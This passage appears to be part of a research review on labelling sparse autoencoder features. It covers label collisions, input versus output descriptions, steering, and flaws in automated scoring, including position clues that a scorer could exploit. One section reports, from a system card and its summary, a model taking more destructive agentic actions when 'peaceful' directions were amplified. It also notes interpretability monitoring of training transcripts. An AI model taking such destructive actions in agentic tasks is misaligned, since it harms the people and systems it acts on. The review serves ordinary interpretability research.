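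Zhang and Wang found a much smaller difference with another measure of importance. In more than 600 autoencoders, they ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation. A scorer saw three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and used the label to put them in order. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The scorer got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference appeared in about two-thirds of the autoencoders but was not significant in two of the seven designs.

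Ranking by strength tests more than whether a feature has one meaning, since a label can name the right concept even if it doesn't predict how strongly the feature fires. Zhang and Wang therefore also trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts and no labels. The dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept. Labels for the most active or most damaging features are therefore likely to be somewhat worse than the dictionary's average score suggests, and in some models much worse.

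### When many features share one label

Even a label with perfect recall and precision may not identify its feature, because several features can fit the same description, as the 62 features at the start of a text do. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision and measures it in a set of labels written by people.

The labels come from Marks and colleagues' Sparse Feature Circuits project, which traced groups of features that together produce a behavior in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. McCann counted 722 features but only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" is the label for 101 features, and 593 (82%) share a label with at least one other feature.

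To express the loss as a single number, McCann calculated how many bits of information a label gives about a feature's identity. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Identifying one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n more. Averaging over all features, the information in the labels is

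I = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels. Suppose there are eight features. Four share one label, two share another, and the remaining two have labels of their own. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits. The labels leave 2 bits missing for half of the features, 1 bit for a quarter, and none for the rest, or 1.25 bits on average. They therefore supply 1.75 of the 3 bits.

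Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and its label supplies an average of 6.65, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The loss is zero for the 129 features with unique labels and 6.66 bits for those labeled "plural nouns", which account for about a third of the average loss.

The paper's counts have two problems. McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747. Removing the one duplicate he mentions leaves 746, not 722, and he does not account for the other 24. These could not change the main finding, because even if all 24 had unique labels, the proportion of features sharing a label would still be 79%. McCann also writes that "plural nouns" spans 18 layers, but his table counts combinations of a layer and a component, such as the attention output of layer 3, so the number of layers may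 be considerably smaller.

The choice of features is a more serious limitation. Marks and colleagues used these circuits mainly to study grammar, including how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. The 15 most common labels, which cover 45% of the features, are all about singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she". A random sample from a dictionary would include far more topics, so we can't assume the 82% rate holds for dictionaries in general.

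Many of the repeated labels are also unsurprising. A model that uses the plural of a noun in several layers will probably have a feature for it in each of them, and two models will both have such features. A reader usually knows which model and layer a feature belongs to. If the 101 features were spread evenly over the 18 sites, knowing the site would leave between five and six candidates, or about 2.5 bits instead of 6.66. (If McCann counted the same site in both models as one, there could be as few as three candidates in each dictionary.)

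Knowing the site does not always distinguish features that have the same label. Ten features labeled "she" share a site, as do nine labeled "he" and nine labeled "promotes plural verb forms". Even if each site combined both models, at least five features in one dictionary would share each of these labels.

The features with the same label are not necessarily duplicates. In notes on some of them, Marks and colleagues distinguish "plural nouns" features that fire in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. A longer label could have included these differences, but the average label had only three words. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another difference. In Pythia 70M, more features fire on plural nouns than affect the verb's form when researchers alter them.

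Zhang and Wang show that a dictionary can contain features that are hard to tell apart by name. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they add similar information to the reconstruction, but of 316 firings of the first and 57 of the second, only seven coincide. They call this pattern feature sharding and distinguish it from absorption. Labels describing when these two features fire would have to differ, even though labels describing what they contribute might be the same.

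McCann expects automatically written labels to collide at least as often as human ones but did not test any. His method would probably undercount such collisions, because it counts only identically worded labels. Automatic labels are often full sentences, so two with the same meaning will rarely match word for word. Even in the human set, "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" count as different labels, although NP stands for noun phrase.

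### Testing whether a label identifies its feature

Ordinary detection doesn't penalize collision. If two features fire on nearly the same passages and have the same label, the label will get nearly the same score for both, and that score may be high. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether a label separates its feature from similar ones:

1. Find the eight features whose firings overlap most with those of the feature being tested.
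2. For each of these neighbors, choose four pairs of passages. In one passage of each pair, only the tested feature fires, and in the other, only the neighbor does.
3. Give a scorer the tested feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire in each passage.
4. Count how often the passage on which the tested feature really fires gets the higher probability.

Suppose the tested feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor fires on plural nouns in cooking. The label "plural nouns" fits both passages, so the scorer can only guess, and the score for that neighbor will be about 0.50. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. The method needs 32 pairs, or 64 judgments, for each feature, and the result depends on how the researcher chooses the neighbors. McCann describes the score but does not calculate it for any labels.

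His alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, as though the label were almost worthless. Slightly rewording each copy of the label would remove the penalty without helping the reader.

Delisle and Tan's harder test, in which the silent passages activate a feature with a similar direction, is the closest thing to a measured discrimination score. It used automatic labels and random features from ordinary dictionaries, so it avoided the narrow subject matter of McCann's set. Averaged over the eight models, the AUROC for random features was 0.77 with random silent passages and 0.68 with the harder ones. The labels still helped to tell a feature from its neighbor, but their advantage over chance fell by about a third.

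## Does a label predict what a feature does to the model's output?

Nearly all the tests described so far compare a label with the text on which a feature fires. People also use labels to predict how a feature changes the model's output. They rely on these predictions when they steer a model, which means adding a feature's direction to the activation vector, or removing it, while the model runs. The predictions can be wrong even when the label describes the text accurately.

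*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on words such as "cat" and "kitten". Amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Neither "cats" nor "affectionate words" is a complete label for this feature, because the first predicts only when it fires and the second predicts only its effect on the output.

### Why the two can differ

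A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the activation vector. Later layers turn that vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Nothing in the autoencoder's training requires a feature to raise the logits of the words that made it fire.

The cat feature fires on cats, but suppose that each unit of its activation raises the logit of "cute" by 0.6 and the logit of "cat" by only 0.1. At an activation of 5, the two logits rise by 3 and 0.5. Relative to a token whose logit stays the same, "cute" becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as before, while "cat" becomes about 1.6 times as likely.

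Such mismatches are expected in a model that predicts the next token. The word after "cat" is rarely "cat", so a feature that activates on "cat" and helps predict the next token will often promote words that tend to follow "cat" rather than "cat" itself. A label based on the activating text can therefore describe that text accurately and still mislead someone who wants to steer the model with the feature.

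### An early test on neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL predict how those neurons affect the model's output. In their example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" and should answer 2024. They record a neuron's activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then insert it while the model reads the 2023 sentence. If the neuron represents the year, as its label "years" suggests, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

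The actual tasks were converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons, from 1% to 100% of those available. They chose the groups by the score of a GPT-4 label that named the concept, by how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept in the test sentences, or at random.

On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as editing neurons chosen at random. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but far worse than choosing neurons by their activations.

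Choosing neurons by activation had an advantage because it used the test sentences. The test was also difficult for any single neuron to pass, because GPT-2 spreads a concept over many neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Sparse features should be more likely to pass a test like this.

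### Scoring a label by the feature's effect

The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues devised for sparse features measures whether text written under steering makes a label more plausible. Let x be a prompt and z the label. The model continues the prompt once normally, producing the text g, and once with the feature amplified, producing the text i. A scorer model then estimates how likely the label is as a description of what each text contains in an amplified amount. The score is

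S = Eₓ[ E log p(z | i) − E log p(z | g) ]

where Eₓ is the average over prompts and the inner averages are over continuations. If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A label that fits both texts equally well contributes nothing.

The score would be easy to inflate by pushing harder. A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, and a label for those words is then trivial to write. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions for the next token, p, and its predictions under steering, p′:

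σ = Eₓ[ Σ p log (p / p′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If a model normally divides its probability equally between two words, an intervention that shifts this to 90% and 10% has a strength of 0.51, and one that shifts it to 99% and 1% has a strength of 1.61. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues searched for an amount of amplification that gave a strength within about 10% of a target.

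They took 40 prompts per feature and cut each off at the first token where the feature fired. The explainer wrote a label based on ten of these prompts and the next tokens that steering made more likely. They used the other 30 prompts for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens.

The feature for reputation, which scored only 0.60 on detection, is easier to label by its effect on the output than by the passages where it fires. One word is enough to describe the effect. The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, so describing those passages would mean describing everything that leads the model to expect such a word, which amounts to describing much of the model's computation. Paulo and colleagues expect the advantage of labeling by effect to grow with more capable models, whose reasons for expecting a word may become harder to summarize.

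In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features had higher intervention scores than features from a random autoencoder or real features with shuffled labels. Scores were higher in later layers. Across features, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so features that were hard to describe from their input tended to be slightly easier to describe from their output. Each feature had a separate label for each test, so the correlation shows that different features are easy to describe in different ways. It doesn't measure how badly an ordinary label predicts the output.

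### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did measure that. They compared ordinary labels, written from top-activating examples, with labels from two methods that look only at the output:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to compute logits. It gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the direction promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most.
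- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature amplified. It gives the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the list of average changes.

VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and no text. But it skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it works worse for features in early layers. TokenChange includes the effects of the layers that VocabProj skips.

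For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature at four strengths while the model continued short prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then read the label and picked the set of texts that matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the second group, it only needs to activate on one sentence in the first, so a label with a precision of 0.2 could pass.

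Across more than 12,000 features and neurons from four models, ordinary labels usually did better on the input test and output labels on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence worked best overall. On Gemma 2, it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

Even then, the judge often failed to recognize a feature's effect. With the best labels, it picked the right texts about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream, the main activation vector that each layer reads and adds to. For features of MLP blocks, which are among the components that add to that vector, it did so only 45% to 50% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a single MLP block changes the vector gradually, which makes its features harder to steer with. They also describe the test as fairly noisy, so some failures may not be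 due to the labels.

They read and compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma Scope features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label named a broader idea than the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Output evidence therefore added something understandable for 46 of the 100 features. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

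Output labels can also help find inputs that activate features silent on the sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that were silent in Neuronpedia's data and built up to 1,600 prompts for each from the words it promoted or suppressed. Sixty-two percent of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features fired on at least one of their prompts. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just the start-of-text marker and one word. A feature that fires on such a prompt may not fire on the same word in ordinary prose.

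Both output methods depend on the model's vocabulary. They reveal little about a feature that tracks a position in the text, for example, because no particular word expresses its role.

### Reading the weights directly

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses neither the explainer nor the text. It compares a feature's encoder weights with the vector that represents each input token to find which tokens should activate the feature. It then compares the feature's decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses for prediction to find which tokens the feature should promote. This second step is essentially VocabProj.

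They then check whether the resulting list of tokens is coherent. To pass, the top ten tokens must be similar in spelling and close in the model's vector space, and a few tokens must stand out from the rest. One Gemma 2 9B feature that passes has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" in its list.

On the output side, an average of 24.01% of features per layer passed all three tests in Gemma 2 2B, and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. Looser thresholds would raise the percentages, so they don't show that three-quarters of the features lack a describable effect. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

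In the Gemma models, more features passed near the beginning and the end than in the middle. The division was sharper in Llama 3.1 8B, where almost no features passed on the output side in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. On the input side, many passed at the start and hardly any after the first third of the model. Gemma 2 uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Llama 3.1 8B uses a separate table for each, so its features can line up with one and not the other. An early Llama feature may therefore have a good input label but no matching output label that anyone could read from its decoder direction.

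Liu and Deng checked the output lists by setting features to zero in running models. For each of 100 features per layer that had passed the tests, they used the prompt on which it fired most strongly and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparable features that had failed. The lists therefore predict effects on the output, at least on the prompts where the features fire most strongly.

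A feature that fails may still affect the model in important ways. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, and Liu and Deng found features whose directions strongly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Some determine which tokens a given token attends to, and others make later tokens attend more to a given token. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a similar feature without that role. For the second kind, the range was 9 to 37 times. Neither a list of promoted words nor a label written from top-activating examples would show these effects.

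### Describing both ends and the connection

Liu, Li and colleagues, who use the cat illustration, built DAFI, an AI agent that writes three descriptions for each feature: what makes it fire, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. The agent tests its descriptions and uses the failures to revise them, for up to ten rounds.

Its output score adds the logit increases of the promoted tokens that a description covers, subtracts the decreases of any suppressed tokens it wrongly covers, and divides the result by the total increase for all promoted tokens. Suppose the cat feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader "adjectives for animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2)/6, or 0.50, which is just enough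 to pass.

On 100 Gemma Scope features, DAFI's output score averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison favors DAFI, which used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per feature and revised its descriptions against the same kind of score that Liu and colleagues report, while TokenChange got one attempt without feedback. It still shows that a single attempt misses better descriptions of many effects. In a larger set of 250 features, the share whose three descriptions all passed rose from 8% to 80% with revision.

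For 215 of the 250 features, the descriptions of both the input and the output passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these pairs with the help of a language model:

- **Equivalent (29.3%)**: both descriptions name the same concept. One feature fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- **Shift (63.7%)**: the concepts differ but have an understandable connection. One feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Puglia".
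- **Break (7.0%)**: the evidence shows no connection. One feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

So the input and output descriptions referred to different concepts for 70.7% of these features. The table shows four features from the middle group with their Neuronpedia labels, which are based only on activating examples.

| Neuronpedia label | Fires on | Promotes |
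|---|---|---|
| Trucks and related vehicles | Trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| Mswati III, monarch of Swaziland | Mswati and Swaziland | "Prince", "Royal", "King" |
| Currency and exchange rates | Currency terms | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
| Isolation and individualism | "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" |

The 70.7% figure overestimates how often a label would mislead someone about the output. A reader who sees "trucks" could guess that the feature promotes words about freight, though far fewer would guess "disgusting" from "isolation and individualism". The groups are also hard to tell apart, since two researchers who independently sorted 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who used different categories and wrote labels differently, found similar input and output labels for 41% of their features. In both studies, the input and output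 descriptions differed for most of the features included, but both left out features that lacked a good input or output description.

Knowing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output can help with steering. Liu and colleagues took 500 pairs of a concept and a feature that was supposed to represent it, and had a language model use DAFI's descriptions to judge which features would steer well. The steering score was 23.2% higher than without selection, averaged over different numbers of retained pairs.

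### When amplifying a feature suppresses the behavior

A list of the words a feature promotes still isn't enough to predict how a model will behave over a whole task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners in April 2026, is an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model analyzes the "dual role" of features for transgressive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card's findings, strongly amplifying features for unsafe or risky code made the unsafe behavior less common. The proposed explanation is that these features represent both the act and its bad connotation, so amplifying them leads the model to refuse.

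Someone who had only the label "unsafe and risky code" would have predicted the opposite, because they would naturally assume that more of the feature means more of the behavior. The label names what the features are about, but not whether the model is treating the act as something to do or to avoid.

A single feature could make an act more likely at one strength and trigger a refusal at another. Suppose that each unit of activation adds one unit to the model's tendency to carry out the act and one unit to an internal signal that the act is wrong, and that the model refuses once this signal reaches 5. The feature would then make the act more likely at an activation of 2 but cause a refusal at 8. A researcher who tested only one of these strengths would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. This explanation also doesn't settle what weakening the feature would do, since that would reduce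 both the tendency to act and the signal against it.

The reported reversal comes from strong amplification, which may push a feature well beyond its usual range. The reversal is therefore better evidence about the risks of steering by label than about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. It also matters less for the monitoring of training transcripts that Anthropic describes in the same card, because monitoring depends on when internal activations rise, not on what amplifying them would do.

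*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports a similarly surprising result for directions that represent emotions. Amplifying "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while amplifying frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer. Positive emotions were also more active than usual before destructive actions in transcripts without steering. The summary calls these directions emotion vectors and doesn't present them as sparse features, but anyone choosing a direction by its name would face the same problem, since few people would expect "peaceful" to make a model more destructive.

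## How far can the scores themselves be trusted?

Much of the evidence so far consists of automated scores, which are meant to measure how well a label describes its feature. But clues in the test passages might make the label unnecessary to the scorer, or a different set of passages might have produced quite a different score. Even an accurate label may describe something that the language model didn't learn in training.

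### Clues in the test passages

In fuzzing, a scorer judges whether the bracketed tokens in a text fit a label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder. The language models that took these tests averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignores the label and the text and checks only whether the middle token is in brackets scores 0.979.

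The clue comes from how the software prepares the passages. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. The software cuts most passages to 17 tokens and centers the firing ones on their strongest activation, so the ninth token is the peak in 91.3% of firing passages. It then puts brackets around every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. A silent passage has no peak, so the software chooses positions at random, but it restarts its random number generator from the same point for each one. As a result, the brackets fall in the same places in every silent passage of a test, and those places almost never include the ninth token.

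The number of brackets also reveals whether a passage is firing or silent. Silent passages average 3.6 bracketed tokens, compared with 1.9 for firing passages. This is because the software brackets only the stronger activations in firing passages, but sets the number of brackets in silent passages by counting every active token in the firing ones. A rule that uses only the number of brackets scores 0.969.

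Neuronpedia doesn't store the brackets, so Chen had to rebuild them from the software's current code and infer which version had produced the tests. The main uncertainty is where the brackets fell in the silent passages. If the software had chosen new positions for each silent passage, about 21% of them (3.6/17) would have had brackets on the ninth token by chance. The middle-token rule would then score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The rule based on the number of brackets would still score 0.969, because it doesn't depend on their positions.

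The language models showed little sign of using the middle-token clue. Chen looked at passages, drawn from 50 features, where the clue points to the wrong answer. Each of three scorers judged 11 firing passages without brackets on the middle token and five silent passages with them. The scorers correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 and rejected all five. The sample is small, but a scorer that relied on the clue would have got most of these passages wrong. The evidence on whether scorers used the number of brackets is less clear. They did somewhat better on features where that clue was more reliable, but those features may also have been easier to recognize.

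Other versions of the test have similar problems. In 27 newer Neuronpedia tests of 12 Gemma features, the peak can be anywhere in a passage of 127 tokens, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. A rule based on the number of brackets still scores 0.981, while the language models score 0.794. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's library, always brackets the 25th of 32 tokens in a silent passage but rarely in a firing one, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi was giving the explainer ten of the 50 firing passages that it later used to test the label. A label can do well on those passages by describing details that don't appear in the feature's other firings.

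In simulation, a scorer can do fairly well without identifying which tokens make a feature fire. Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens. The real activations are 0, 0, 4, 0 in the first and all zero in the second. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38.

A correlation of about 0.2 on OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL doesn't require any understanding of individual tokens. The data lists each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. In a sample of 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout those five excerpts and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations. GPT-4's predictions, which used the labels, averaged 0.160, though GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts and so couldn't have used this clue.

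### Do labels still help without the position clue?

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in them. For each of 49 features, Chen used five passages around one of its firings and five chosen at random. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev rated every token, as in simulation, and its ratings correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average. Shuffling the labels among the features reduced this to 0.013. Always predicting the peak at the same position gave a correlation of at most 0.015.

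These figures are correlations from a different test, so they can't be compared with the fuzzing accuracies of 0.979 and 0.838. They do show that the labels contain information a scorer can use. Most of Jev's score came from telling tokens apart within a passage rather than from recognizing which passages the feature fired on.

Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, and used Jev through its public interface. The main finding also doesn't depend on a commercial product with secret training data. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, had a correlation of 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

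The clues may affect how high features score more than how they compare with each other. Jev's average correlation was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new ones. The new passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the missing clue isn't the only cause of the drop. The features kept much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. In a test planned in advance, Chen found no clear evidence that the position clue changed the ranking, though the test might have missed a modest effect.

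However, a model trained on such passages could learn the clues. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from Neuronpedia's stored passages and their labels. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on unseen features, but the same network trained without labels reached 0.438. On the new passages, the version trained with labels fell to 0.193. Training an explainer or scorer to get high scores on the stored data therefore risks teaching it how the software prepares a test.

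### Different passages, different scores

A score may also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by changing one part of the scoring procedure at a time and checking whether the same features still scored well. They used two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment, although some experiments had fewer.

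The researchers compared four sources of text, five random draws of passages, two explainers, and several wordings of the same label. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The tests were simulation, detection, fuzzing, and purity, which checks whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that express the label most clearly.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

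ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

For example, if the variance between features is 0.01 and repeated tests of the same feature have a variance of 0.03, the result is 0.25, meaning that three-quarters of the variation comes from the testing. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. An estimate can be slightly negative when the test detects no lasting differences between features. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

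| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, agreement was much higher when the passages stayed the same (the last two rows) than when they changed (the first two). Rewording a label made little difference to simulation or detection, but drawing new passages from the same text left almost no agreement about which features had good labels. The rewording result may be slightly too favorable, because Gemini Flash both wrote the new wordings and scored them.

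Each new draw also produced a new label, so the labels could have caused the disagreement. They clearly didn't for one Pythia feature, whose five labels were nearly identical. Its simulation score still varied from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

The small size of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. The detection test used only ten passages where the feature fired and ten where it didn't. A score from 20 passages has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.11, depending on where the mistakes fall. In any one draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across the Pythia features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so chance alone could account for the differences between them. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, which reduces the standard error to about 0.03, and their scores were much more spread out. Their detection scores should therefore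 be more repeatable than those in the table.

The average simulation score for about 240 Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent chance differences would mostly cancel out over so many features, so something that affected all of them probably also changed. In addition, the simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print asks for one rating per text, whereas OpenAI's method asks for one per token, so their version gives far fewer numbers to correlate. The low values in the simulation column may therefore reflect this version of the test more than simulation in general.

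Fuzzing did poorly in every row, even though it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. In this version, the average Pythia fuzzing score was 0.53 to 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.50, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, small random changes can reorder them. This result is a good reason to check a fuzzing test's stability before relying on it, but it doesn't show that all fuzzing tests are unstable.

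### When disagreement comes from the feature

Low agreement between sources of text doesn't always mean the test is unreliable. The four sources were the Pile, C4 (a collection of web pages), Wikipedia, and source code from GitHub. Suppose a feature fires on the word "class" in a programming language and on a few unrelated words elsewhere. The label "class definitions in code" should score well on GitHub and badly on Wikipedia. Both scores would be correct, and averaging them would hide where the label works.

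Van der Ben and colleagues accept this explanation for very different sources, but not for the Pile and C4, which they describe as general web text. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 no more than chance would predict. However, the Pile also contains specialized collections, so some differences could still be real. The comparison is also weak. Two random lists of ten from about 190 features would share only about half a feature on average, so even no overlap would be close to chance. The low agreement between draws from the Pile is stronger evidence of noise, because the source of text is the same.

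The results matter most for claims that one type of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three autoencoder designs and estimated how much choices such as the design and the source of text contributed to the variation in scores. The design accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. The exception was detection on Apertus, where their table gives 15% and their body text gives 11%. The source of text accounted for 23% to 60%.

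These percentages depend on the options the researchers chose. Replacing web text with source code is a large change, while the three designs may be about equally easy to label. Jin and colleagues also found almost identical label scores for four designs. Even so, if two papers used different passages, a difference of a few hundredths between their scores is weak evidence about the autoencoders.

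### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

A label can pass a stable, well-designed test and still describe something that was present before training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in four versions:

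- **Trained**: the ordinary model.
- **Untrained**: the model as it was just before training began.
- **Randomized**: the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size.
- **Partly randomized**: the same, but with the trained vectors for the input and output tokens left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

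For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored noticeably worse than those from the trained version, but the gap was narrower in larger models. With only 100 features per autoencoder, the experiment could have missed small differences.

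The control helps to explain the result. A model with random weights still receives the same vector each time it reads a given token, and its random layers transform that vector but preserve the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for a particular word, even though the model has never learned what the word means. In the untrained model, for instance, one feature's strongest activations are all on "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. In the control, the same word has a different vector each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent direction to find for it.

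A high score for such a feature is correct. If the label is "the word 'papers'" and the feature fires on that word, the label predicts the feature well. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the model had learned a concept, and some labels make that error easy. In its strongest examples, one feature in a fully randomized model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept and misses the simple pattern.

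Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would distinguish the trained models from the random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in the passages that the explainer had read. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

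Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where features tend to be more abstract. It didn't rise in the same way in the random models, where most features fired on only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained models, because the control had it too. The trained models differed in having some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An average label score doesn't separate these features from the many that respond to single words.

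Earlier experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its label scores, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. Another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess may be a special case, because a useful chess concept such as a fork isn't tied to a single input symbol in the way that a meaning is tied to a word, which is also rare in text.

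They also state that their results don't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. They tested one family of models with one explainer, and in the examples they looked at, the features from trained models were more complex. They question the use of an average label score as proof that autoencoders find learned features.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they let those directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder directions at random values, so training could change only how strong a match each feature needed to fire and what it then added to the reconstruction.

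For Gemma 2 2B, the headline label score was 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The label test was run only once, so it doesn't show how much the 0.03 difference would vary between training runs. The baselines also reconstructed the activations almost as well, explaining 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder.

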